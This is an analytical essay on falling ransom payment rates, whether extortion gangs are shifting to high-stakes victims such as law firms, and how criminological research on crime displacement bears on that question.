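# Falling ransom payment rates, AI-assisted extortion and the choice of high-stakes victims

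## How digital extortion works and the argument to be tested

In digital extortion, a criminal breaks into an organisation's computers and demands money to undo the damage or to refrain from doing more. The best-known tool is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that only the holder of a secret key can read them again. Ransomware became a workable business around 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with cryptocurrency payment, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA). Early attacks mostly hit single machines, but by 2018 gangs were targeting whole company networks, where a stoppage does more harm and the ransom can be higher.

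Companies responded by keeping better backups. A firm that can rebuild its systems from a clean copy doesn't need to buy a key, so gangs began copying data before locking it and threatening to publish the copy. This is called double extortion. Some groups have since stopped locking data and rely entirely on the threat to publish or sell it, which is called data-theft-only extortion. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, describes publication as the main source of pressure today, because companies are generally better prepared to lose data than to see it published.

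Even that threat has weakened, and most victims now refuse to pay. The question is whether extortionists react by seeking out victims with more to lose, such as law firms, and whether artificial intelligence lets them find such victims with little effort.

### How an attack runs

An intruder first gets in through a stolen password, an unpatched machine, or a phone call in which they pose as IT support. They then search the network and copy whatever seems worth money. Copying is now routine, and occurred in 76% of the cases behind Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report from a firm that helps victims respond to extortion. If the intruder also locks the data, they do so late in the attack, and many organisations don't know that they are victims until then.

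The demand usually carries a short deadline. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes extortionists claiming to be ShinyHunters who call or email a company's employees and give it 72 hours to pay in bitcoin. If the victim stalls, the extortionists can name it and publish its data on their website, known as a leak site. Victims who pay normally don't appear there, so leak sites list mostly those who refused and are a poor measure of the total number of victims.

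Outsiders rarely see a negotiation from the criminals' side, but in October 2026 an unidentified source posted thousands of internal messages from the Silent Ransom Group. This Russia-based gang steals data, mostly from American law firms, and has largely given up encryption. In *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, Martin (2026) reports that the gang tracked victims much as a sales team tracks customers, from "chat" through "offer" and "contract" to "gold". In one case members mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero", and later entries rose in steps to a $6 million contract. The gang recorded about $200 million in settlements across dozens of organisations. Martin could not verify that total, but the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis tied some of the cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group.

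After payment, the gang has to turn the cryptocurrency into money it can spend. It typically splits the sum and passes it through several exchanges to make it harder to trace. Some exchanges knowingly help, and the US Treasury has sanctioned one of them, SUEX.

### Who does the work

One gang seldom does all of this. Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers lease their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. The lease often includes a leak site, a negotiation portal and help with laundering. Developers compete hard for affiliates. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, and Qilin, one of the biggest, lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom.

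At an earlier stage, access brokers collect ways into company networks, often by buying stolen passwords in bulk, then check which ones work and sell those. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Chainalysis had traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, the same as in previous years.

How brokers set prices bears directly on the choice of victims. A broker works out which company an access belongs to, estimates the size of its network, and looks up the company's value in a public register such as Britain's Companies House or a commercial database such as ZoomInfo. The NCSC and NCA described this practice in 2023, so screening (using research to decide which possible victims are worth an attack) does not depend on the latest AI. Most victims in 2023 were hit by opportunistic intrusions, and criminals did most of their screening after the break-in. Singling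 out one organisation in advance gave a far poorer return. Anyone who claims that gangs now pick their victims beforehand has to explain what has changed since 2023.

Criminals also fitted the method to the victim. Some groups locked the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which can't work without their computers, but stole data without locking systems at law firms and healthcare providers, where privacy matters more. In August 2025 the group DragonForce began offering affiliates an analysis of the data they had stolen, along with call scripts and draft letters tailored to the victim. The fee can exceed 20% of the ransom, according to Europol, and DragonForce markets the service mainly to affiliates who attack organisations with high revenue. Some affiliates might give up a fifth of their takings for this, which suggests that knowing what a victim has to lose is valuable and that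 working it out still takes effort.

### Restored operations and silence

A victim can pay for two things. The first is a key that unlocks the files so that operations can resume, and the victim finds out soon after paying whether it works. The second is a promise that the gang will delete the stolen data and tell nobody. The victim cannot check that promise, because the gang can easily make and hide a copy.

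Such promises have proved unreliable. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through Klue, a software supplier. After someone reportedly paid for deletion, a separate criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. The leaked Silent Ransom Group chats identified several organisations that had paid to keep their names out of the news.

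Paying for silence also achieves less than it seems to, even if the gang keeps its word, because the victim usually still has to notify regulators and the people whose data it lost, and they can still sue. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) therefore treats paying for silence as a legal and regulatory question, whereas paying for a decryption key can be a matter of survival. Nearly 80% of Coveware's data-theft-only cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Coveware advises against paying for silence, and its clients are people who sought help, so victims at large may behave differently. Still, about a fifth paid despite that advice and that record. The argument depends more on who those victims are than on the overall payment rate.

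### High-stakes victims and large ones

A high-stakes victim is one whose expected loss from disclosure or disruption is large relative to the ransom demanded, regardless of its headcount or revenue.

Google was a large victim with little at stake when intruders got into one of its databases in June 2025. The database was kept on Salesforce, a customer-records service. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the intruders took basic and largely public information about small and medium-sized businesses, such as names and contact details. Threatening to publish such information gives an extortionist little leverage, even over a rich company.

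A law firm in the leaked chats illustrates the opposite case. Its representative told the Silent Ransom Group that the firm knew someone had entered its New York office and copied files onto a flash drive. Its executives had authorised $1 million to settle, and they wanted proof that every copy would be destroyed. Even the biggest law firms are far smaller than Google, but they hold other people's secrets. *FBI Warns Cyber Extortion Group Is Targeting Law Firms*, a June 2026 article from the investigative reporting network OCCRP, notes that stolen legal data can expose people far beyond the firm attacked.

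Coveware likewise calls employee count a weak predictor of extortion risk and gives more weight to factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the ability to recover. The definition of a high-stakes victim compares the loss with the ransom, so a victim becomes less high-stakes when the gang raises its demand. A law firm facing a $10 million loss is a high-stakes victim if the demand is $500,000, but hardly one if it is $9 million.

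### The argument in five steps

1. Fewer victims pay.
2. Attackers respond by changing whom they attack instead of stopping.
3. Willingness to pay for silence is highest where fiduciary or reputational exposure is high.
4. AI makes such victims cheaper to find and to price.
5. So extortion concentrates on them.

Law firms have considerable fiduciary and reputational exposure. Fiduciary exposure is the loss an organisation faces because it holds other people's secrets or money under a legal duty of loyalty or confidence. Reputational exposure is the business it would lose if clients or the public learned of the breach or what it exposed.

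Premise 1 is the safest, though how far payment rates have fallen depends on which victims are counted. Among clients of the security firm GuidePoint, for instance, the share who paid dropped from 50% to just under 21% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), but the later figure is based on 29 cases.

Coveware, which handles these cases, supported premise 2 in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), arguing that shrinking profits were forcing gangs to choose their victims more carefully. As evidence, it reported that a member of the Medusa gang had offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access, and that the Silent Ransom Group focused narrowly on insurers and law firms. But Coveware expected the gangs to go after large enterprises that could afford a large ransom. That prediction is about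 ability to pay, whereas premise 3 is about willingness, and Coveware conceded in the same report that attacks tailored to big companies cost more and got paid less often than average. It may have been right that gangs would choose more carefully but wrong about which victims they would choose. A year later it published an open letter warning senior partners at law firms that several groups were studying the profile pages on their firms' websites.

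Sensitive data alone is not enough to support Premise 3. In 2025 the gang CL0P stole data from many companies at once through a flaw in Oracle's business software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) ranks the campaign among CL0P's least successful at getting victims to engage or pay. Yet much of the data was commercially sensitive and the victims generally couldn't determine what had been taken, which should have been ideal for the extortionist. If law firms behave differently, it is probably because of their duties to clients.

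Premise 4 has the weakest support so far. Europol reports that ransomware services are adding AI functions to attract affiliates, and The Record cites a warning from Chainalysis that AI is helping to industrialise break-ins to victims' systems. Neither observation is about finding victims with a lot to lose or judging what they would pay. A partner's profile page already makes a phone number, an email address and a field of practice public, but AI could read ten thousand such pages in an afternoon and rank the partners as targets.

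Even if all four premises are true, step 5 follows only if the gain from targeting high-stakes victims outweighs any extra difficulty of breaking into their systems and any greater risk that they involve the police. "Concentrates" could also mean that these victims account for a rising share of attacks or a rising share of ransom revenue, and one can rise without the other. For example, a few multimillion-dollar settlements with law firms would concentrate revenue even if attacks remained as widely spread as before.

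### What else extortionists could do

Falling payments might instead lead to any of at least four other outcomes, and several could happen at once because different gangs can respond differently.

Gangs might respond to falling payment rates by quitting. Some did around 2024, when two leading ransomware brands collapsed, and Coveware expected the survivors to keep downsizing. But *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of victims reached a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026 and that more groups were active, which fits badly with gangs quitting across the whole trade. Such counts rely on leak sites, which list victims who refuse to pay, so a falling payment rate inflates them slightly. If the rate fell from 30% to 20%, the number of refusers would rise by a seventh with no increase in attacks, which is too small an effect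 to hide gangs quitting in large numbers.

Extortion gangs might move to other crimes. Access to a company's network is also useful for fraud or spying, and Coveware expects gangs to look for ways to make money from it besides extortion. The Silent Ransom Group's leader considered this in April 2026, when he suggested targeting a senior employee of a military contractor and said the "monetization" would have to be different. Another member, perhaps joking, suggested that the Russian Ministry of Defense could pay them. Martin found no evidence that the ministry was involved.

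Coveware has predicted a return to locking systems more consistently than any other outcome, in February 2026 and again in October. The reasoning is that a working key is worth something to a victim who can't recover without it, while a promise of silence may be worth nothing. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 56% of attacks ended with encrypted data, up from 50% a year earlier. This is weak support for the prediction, because the figure measures how often encryption succeeded and would also rise if defenders stopped fewer attacks.

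Gangs might instead attack more and smaller victims for less money each. This is the most direct alternative to concentration, and it has worked. In the third quarter of 2025, the Akira group accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases. It attacked many mid-sized companies, demanded less and had a better-than-average payment rate. A year later, Akira had dropped out of Coveware's list of leading groups, and no group on the list had a share above 6%. Akira's method may have stopped paying, or many smaller gangs may have adopted it.

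## What a payment rate measures and how far it has fallen

The first premise, that fewer victims pay, is based largely on cases handled by one company, Coveware. Every quarter it publishes a payment rate, the share of its cases in which the victim paid. At the start of 2019 the rate was 85%, and the average payment was only $12,762. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a quarterly review from the backup-software company that owns Coveware, gives yearly averages of about 77% for 2019, 70% for 2020, 49% for 2021, 40% for 2022, 37% for 2023, 30% for 2024 and 24% for 2025.

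Nearly two-fifths of that fall came between 2020 and 2021. If refusals to pay push gangs towards different victims, that pressure has been building for five years, and most of it came before criminals had capable AI tools.

The recent movements are much smaller. The rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, 20% in the fourth, 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second, the lowest on record. It then rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, which Coveware attributes to normal variation. That is probably right, because the samples are small. Coveware's published shares of cases for the second quarter (17.2% in software services, 14.1% in healthcare and 13.1% in professional services) match 17, 14 and 13 cases out of 99. If there were 99 cases, about 19 victims paid, and four more payments would have brought the rate back to 23%.

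Payment rates for data-theft-only extortion vary even more, since they are based on only some of these cases. They rose from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 25% in the fourth, but had fallen to 15% by the second quarter of 2026. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Coveware's data-theft-only clients paid more often than its clients as a whole, even though Coveware argues that stolen data alone gives an extortionist poor leverage.

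### Who counts as a victim

Other sources give payment rates for 2025 and 2026 that range from about 20% to almost 50%. The rates differ mostly because the sources count payers among different groups of victims.

Coveware counts only organisations that got professional help. In *Law enforcement doxxing raises risk profile for threat actors* (2024), Coveware says its rates are substantially lower than those in industry surveys and attributes this to its service, which helps clients recover without paying. Companies that hire experts may also have been better prepared to begin with. A smaller bias makes the rate too high, because it leaves out companies that throw the ransom note away and never call a negotiator.

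GuidePoint also counts its own clients. Its latest rate must come from six payers out of 29, and two more payers would have raised it to 28%. The drop from a year earlier is too big to dismiss, but the sample is too small to put much weight on the exact level.

Sophos's annual survey reports that 48% of organisations paid in 2026, but it counts only those whose data the attackers encrypted. According to Sophos, that happened in 56% of attacks, so victims paid after encryption in about 27% of all attacks. Any payments by victims whose data the attackers stole but didn't encrypt would raise that figure. Measured across all attacks, Sophos's payment rate is not far from Coveware's.

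The two sources' payment rates still differ for encrypted victims. In the fourth quarter of 2025, attackers encrypted data in 68% of Coveware's cases. If the rest were data-theft-only cases, an overall payment rate of 20% and a data-theft-only rate of 25% imply that about 18% of encrypted victims paid. That is well under half of Sophos' figure, and a different denominator can't explain the gap. Either expert help makes a very large difference, or the two groups of companies were different from the start.

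The Sophos figures are also the main evidence against the first premise. The 48% payment rate for 2026 is barely below the four-year average of 50%. If about half of encrypted victims paid in both years, as is usual, the share of all attacks that led to a payment probably rose slightly, from around 25% to 27%, because encryption succeeded more often than the year before.

In a survey of healthcare organisations by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 51% in 2022 to 31% in 2026. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the response firms and covers a single industry, so a changing mix of industries can't have caused the decline.

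Chainalysis adds up cryptocurrency payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware gangs and compares them with the victims the gangs claim on leak sites. The company's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the share of ransoms paid in 2025 "potentially" reached a record low of 28%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists the company's earlier rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024.

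| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veeam (Coveware's cases) | Clients of a response firm | 85% in early 2019, 24% in 2025, 19% in Q2 2026 |
| GuidePoint | Clients of a security firm | 50% in Q3 2025, just under 21% in Q3 2026 |
| Chainalysis | Traced payments set against claimed victims | 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024, 28% in 2025 |
| Sophos | Survey respondents whose data attackers encrypted | 48% in 2026, four-year average 50% |
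| Ponemon Institute | Healthcare organisations in a survey | 51% in 2022, 31% in 2026 |

A fall of 35 points in one year is suspicious, especially since Coveware's yearly average fell by only six points over the same period. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025. If Chainalysis divides payments by claims, that rise alone would have cut the rate from 63.8% to about 42.5%, three-fifths of the drop. The size of the real fall therefore depends heavily on whether the claims are real.

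### How invented victims lower the rate

Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations in a year. Of these, 300 pay and 700 refuse, and the gangs list all 700 on their leak sites. An analyst who adds the payments to the listings counts 1,000 victims and gets a payment rate of 30%.

The next year is identical, except that the gangs also list 200 victims they made up and 100 they had already listed. The analyst now counts 1,300 victims, so the rate falls to 23%, although no victim has behaved differently.

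Large-scale padding does happen. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) describes a supposed gang called 0APT, which appeared in January 2026 and claimed 91 victims within 48 hours. Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026) reported that the files 0APT offered as stolen data held nothing useful, and that some were just a repeating pattern of empty bytes. In April a rival gang broke into 0APT's servers and leaked its logs. 0APT turned out to be running its leak site from a mobile phone, without the equipment to carry out even one real attack.

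Leak sites listed 3,014 victims in the first quarter of 2026, 15% more than a year earlier. But 549 of those were listed by 0APT, a fake gang. Without them the count is 2,465, about 6% lower than a year earlier, so 0APT alone made a fall look like a rise. In the example above, fake listings in the same proportion would have lowered the payment rate from 30% to 26%.

The number of duplicates is harder to estimate. Bitdefender found 49 organisations that two different groups had each claimed in the first half of 2026. Sometimes an unpaid affiliate had taken the stolen data to another gang, and in other cases the organisation had suffered two break-ins. Bitdefender was specifically looking for such cases, so its count doesn't measure how common they are.

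Trackers also differ in what they include. For the same quarter, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 2,122 victims. The "record" of 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 is smaller than the raw count for the first quarter, so totals are comparable only within one tracker's series.

0APT came too late to affect Chainalysis's rate for 2025. Padded victim lists may still have lowered it, because the response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims that year or copied them from other groups' sites. But gangs also don't list everyone who refuses to pay, and each omission makes payment look more common than it was. The 28% is best read as a sign of the direction, with an uncertainty of perhaps ten percentage points or more.

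### How much the payers pay

Payment rates don't measure the amounts paid, and for amounts the choice between an average and a median matters a great deal. The average, or mean, is the total paid divided by the number of payments. The median is the middle payment when they are ordered by size. A single enormous ransom can double the average of a small sample without changing the median.

| Quarter | Coveware's payment rate | Average payment | Median payment |
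| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Slightly higher than in Q2 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment almost tripled to $1.88 million while the median halved to $150,000. Since half of the payments were at or below the median, the other half must have averaged at least $3.6 million. Coveware attributes the increase in the average to a handful of very large payments over stolen data, several of them connected with the campaign against law firms.

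In the next quarter, the average instead fell by 45% and the median rose by 167%. Coveware thinks the market is splitting in two, with gangs demanding more from mid-sized companies while large ones refuse to pay millions if their systems still work. This may be true, but the figures only weakly support it. With around 20 payments in a quarter, the median is what one or two victims in the middle happened to pay. The median rose, fell and rose again over these five quarters, with no clear trend.

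Median payments differ even more between sources. Chainalysis's median for 2024 was $12,738. The median for the same year was $155,257 in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), an analysis of reports from banks and other financial firms by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Coveware's median for the third quarter of 2024 was $200,000. Chainalysis's figure is presumably lower because blockchain tracing catches many small payments by victims who would never hire a response firm and whose banks noticed nothing.

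Chainalysis's median ransom payment rose to $59,556 in 2025, more than four times the figure for the year before. The median can rise without gangs charging more if victims who used to pay small ransoms stop paying. This probably explains part of the increase, because total payments were roughly flat and fewer victims paid.

Total ransom payments were flat in 2025. Chainalysis reports an 8% fall, from $892 million in 2024 to $820 million in 2025, but this compares a revised total with a first estimate. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, about 1% below the 2025 figure, and it added the rest later as it linked more addresses to gangs. It expects the 2025 total to reach or pass $900 million.

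FinCEN's totals have the same weakness. They show about $1.1 billion in payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, a drop of a third, although the number of incidents fell by only 2%. The analysis covers reports received by 1 February 2025, which left little time to report attacks from late 2024. The amounts also include attempted payments. The reports can't be used to calculate a payment rate, since financial firms mostly file them when money moves. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports involved a victim who didn't pay.

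Insurance Journal (2026) reports that average ransom payments at Cowbell, an American cyber insurance provider, fell by roughly 44% between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell credits better negotiation and better-prepared customers. These smaller payments are compatible with a few multimillion-dollar settlements among Coveware's clients.

### Why fewer victims pay

Backups are the most common explanation for the decline. Veeam attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to backups that were unavailable when the victim needed them, often because someone had changed the settings and nobody had tested a recovery since. Veeam sells backup software, so it has an interest in this finding. But the director of claims at Cowbell, which doesn't sell backup products, also says that customers with good backups and a response plan recover without paying for a decryption key.

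In data-theft cases, legal advice is one reason victims refuse to pay. Coveware says that lawyers who recommend paying to suppress a leak are becoming rare, and that specialist privacy lawyers now start from the position that the client won't pay. Talking to extortionists has also become riskier, because some of them harass companies that reply. Their tactics include "swatting" executives, or making false emergency calls that send armed police to their homes.

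Another reason is distrust of promises to delete data. CL0P's campaigns offer something close to a controlled comparison, because the gang used the same method five times. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid after the first campaign, in 2021, and close to 20% after the second, in March 2023. Around 2.5% paid after the third, which exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit later that year. Coveware recorded no payments in the fourth, in 2024, and the fifth, the Oracle campaign of 2025, did little better.

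The comparison is imperfect because many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what the gang had taken, and the data stolen in the 2024 campaign wasn't very sensitive. Neither was true of the Oracle campaign, so victims' attitudes must have changed as well.

The MOVEit case also shows that a payment rate can be a poor guide to a gang's income. The campaign hit 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, directly or through a supplier, so a 2.5% payment rate means that about 50 to 75 paid. CL0P's previous campaign had a 20% payment rate but only 100 to 150 victims, so about 20 to 30 paid. CL0P therefore probably had more paying victims in the MOVEit campaign, despite the lower rate.

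After police exposed LockBit's broken promises in February 2024, Coveware's payment rate first rose, from 28% to 36% in the following quarter, then fell to 25% by the end of the year. News like this may take time to reach the lawyers and insurers who advise victims. But the exposure can't explain the steepest part of the decline, which came three years earlier.

Police action may reduce total payments more than the payment rate. FinCEN links the lower payments of 2024 to operations against two large gangs, LockBit and ALPHV/BlackCat. Shutting down a gang stops it from collecting money, but gives the victims of other gangs only an indirect reason to refuse. One such reason is that the smaller groups left behind sometimes write bad software. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, a ransomware program whose flawed encryption let some victims recover their files for free.

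### Fewer payers, but not clearly less money

Premise 1 holds for organisations with expert help, because the long decline in the payment rate among Coveware's cases is far too large to be noise. The healthcare survey suggests that the premise holds more widely. It is not established for victims whose data the attackers have encrypted, about half of whom still pay, according to Sophos. It is also unclear whether the decline has continued since late 2025, because Coveware's rate has stayed between 19% and 23% and its samples are too small to distinguish those rates.

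The rest of the argument, though, depends on refusals reducing gangs' income, and a payment rate can't show that. Multiplying Coveware's rate by its average payment gives the average takings per case, with refusals counted as zero. This was about $10,800 in early 2019, $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $357,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's clients in 2019 were different companies, and a few settlements produced most of the last figure, but even the 2025 figure is eight times the 2019 one. Among Coveware's clients, larger ransoms have more than made up for the refusals.

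Chainalysis's figures suggest the opposite for the trade as a whole. The total paid was flat in 2025 while the number of claimed victims rose 50%, so takings per claimed victim fell by at least a third, though padding and reposting would exaggerate that drop. If both patterns are real, an ordinary attack now earns less than before while a small number earn far more, which would give gangs good reason to choose their victims carefully.

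## Displacement: when blocked crime moves and when it stops

Gangs with a reason to choose victims more carefully may not do so. They could carry on as before for less money, or give up. When a measure makes a crime harder or less rewarding and offenders respond by committing a different one, criminologists call this displacement. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in burglary, car theft and street crime.

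Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, credits Thomas Reppetto with identifying five types in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease with adding a sixth, new perpetrators, in 1990. All six could occur in extortion:

- Target: a gang turns from manufacturers with good backups to law firms.
- Tactical: a gang attacks the same companies in a new way, as many did when they added data theft to encryption.
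- Spatial: a gang moves to victims in another country, perhaps one whose police rarely work with foreign investigators.
- Temporal: a gang strikes on a holiday weekend because security staff kept catching it on weekdays.
- Type of crime: a gang uses its access to a network for fraud or spying instead of extortion.
- Perpetrator: a gang quits, and another attacks the companies it would have attacked.

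*Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, doesn't count crimes by new offenders as displacement. It classes them as replacement, because no existing offender has changed their behavior. The distinction matters for premise 2 because if a new gang attacks the same kinds of companies as the old one, the mix of victims stays the same.

Premise 2 is specifically about target displacement. The move to data theft shows that extortionists adapt, but they could use that tactic on the same companies as before, so it isn't evidence that they choose different victims.

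Barr and Pease preferred the word "deflection" to "displacement", because moving a crime away from its intended target is already an achievement. They called displacement benign if the replacement crime does less harm than the original would have, and malign if it does more. A gang that turned from hospitals to online shops would be an example of benign displacement. Turning from online shops to law firms would probably be malign, even with the same number of attacks and the same ransoms, because leaking a law firm's files can also ruin its clients.

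### Why offenders often don't move

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, explained displacement by "choice-structuring properties", the features of a crime that make it attractive or feasible for a particular offender, such as the reward, the skills it takes and the risk of arrest. An offender who can't commit the usual crime will look for one with similar features, and may stop if nothing similar is worth the trouble. Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime at the machines, with no sign that offenders moved to bank robbery. Both crimes yield cash, but robbing a bank takes different skills and carries much more risk.

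The criminologist John Eck added that offenders become less likely to switch as the alternative becomes less familiar. By this standard, extortionists can switch easily between some victims. A gang that buys stolen passwords can use one to enter a law firm about as easily as a factory, and can send much the same ransom note. Targeting a particular law firm is less familiar work, because the gang can no longer use whichever password is for sale and may have to impersonate IT support or send someone to the firm's office. On this theory, gangs are likely to move between victims they can reach by their usual methods, and less likely to take up targeted attacks.

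Extortionists are also the kind of offender most likely to adapt. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that career criminals are more likely than opportunists to continue after a setback, and that people who offend for money look for other crimes that pay similarly.

Barnes argues that prevention works best when it forces offenders to change a lot at once, because they can learn to cope with small, gradual changes and may become more skilled as they do. Payment rates fell over about seven years, which gave gangs plenty of time to learn to steal data, phone employees and harass executives.

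### How often crime moves

The most cited evidence on displacement is a review by Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers evaluations of situational crime prevention, which reduces opportunities for crime, for example with better locks, instead of trying to reform offenders. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had looked for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crime it did not target.

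These 102 evaluations contained 572 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. This is good evidence against the belief that blocked crime always moves somewhere else, but the even balance depends on geography:

| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
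| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Without the spatial checks, displacement appeared in 28% of the remaining 300 checks and diffusion in 17%. Spatial diffusion often occurs because burglars don't know exactly where a prevention scheme ends, so they avoid the neighbouring streets too. Extortion gangs don't work street by street, so the non-spatial results, which are less encouraging, are a better guide to their behaviour.

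The 33% figure is not the probability that extortionists will switch targets. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, many of the evaluations had weak designs, and most didn't allow a comparison between the crime that moved and the crime prevented. Only 13 studies did, and only for spatial displacement. In those studies, on average, less crime moved than was prevented.

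The review may also have missed some displacement. Barnes points out that successful programmes are more likely to be evaluated and published, and that many studies covered too few crimes to detect a shift. Offenders might also move somewhere the evaluators didn't look. Barr and Pease concluded that no study could rule out total displacement.

Displacement sometimes cancels nearly all the gain from blocking a crime. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1970, and new cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the overall theft rate hardly changed, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, because thieves took older cars. Cars without the locks were easy to spot, plentiful, and took no new skill to steal.

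### Hidden precautions protect everyone

The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can switch on after a theft to find the vehicle. In the United States, nothing on the outside showed which cars had one, so a thief ran the same risk with every car. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed. The owners who bought the device and their insurers received less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people bought it.

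In Mexico, by contrast, Ford installed LoJack only in certain models and certain states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme, so 18% of the reduction had moved. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, even in states where the protected cars had become harder to steal. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to thieves supplying a market for parts that fit particular models. Cornish and Clarke's theory predicts this pattern, in which thieves travelled to get the same reward instead of settling for a different car nearby.

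A policy of not paying ransoms is mostly a hidden precaution. A gang can see from the internet that a server lacks a security update, but it can't see whether the company has working backups or whether its directors would refuse to pay. Refusals therefore reduce what the gang can expect to earn from every attack, including attacks on companies that would have paid. As with LoJack, those who refuse bear the losses while most of the benefit goes to others.

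LoJack is an imperfect comparison because it also got thieves arrested. Arrest rates were three times higher for stolen cars that had it, and in Los Angeles it led police to 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts. When a victim refuses to pay a ransom, the gang loses only the time and money it spent on the attack.

Gangs can also partly predict who will refuse to pay. They know from experience who has paid them, and if manufacturers usually refuse while law firms usually pay, they can learn as much from a company's industry as Mexican car thieves could from a Ford's model. A public promise not to pay, if gangs believe it, also helps them identify likely refusers, as does a legal ban that covers only some organisations.

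Whether refusals reduce extortion or push it onto other victims therefore depends on how well gangs can tell likely payers from likely refusers. If they can't tell them apart, refusals protect everyone. Better information about victims would turn refusal from a hidden precaution into a visible one, so premise 4, on the cost of finding and pricing victims, matters a great deal to the argument.

### What happened after police action online

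The best-studied attempts to suppress an online criminal trade have targeted "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. A DDoS attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working.

In December 2018 police seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the services was attracting visitors at a new address three days later. Someone had registered that address in June and left it unused, so the operators had apparently prepared for a seizure. Customers could still log in with their old accounts.

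Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger operation in *Assessing the Aftermath*. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but their new sites drew 80 to 90% fewer visits. DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% and recovered within about six weeks, though some of that fall may have been the usual lull around Christmas. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

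The recovery came mainly from new, small booters, none of which gained a large share of the market. This perpetrator displacement undid most of the effect on attacks, even though 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Two operators of those 23 openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find freelance programming work. Most booters earn very little, so their operators lose little by quitting. A ransomware gang with multimillion-dollar settlements has much more reason to continue.

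In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. This earlier measure targeted the booters' income, so it is more like a refusal to pay. Vu and colleagues note that the booters lost significant revenue and switched to cryptocurrency. This was tactical displacement, since the booters sold the same service and changed only how they collected the money.

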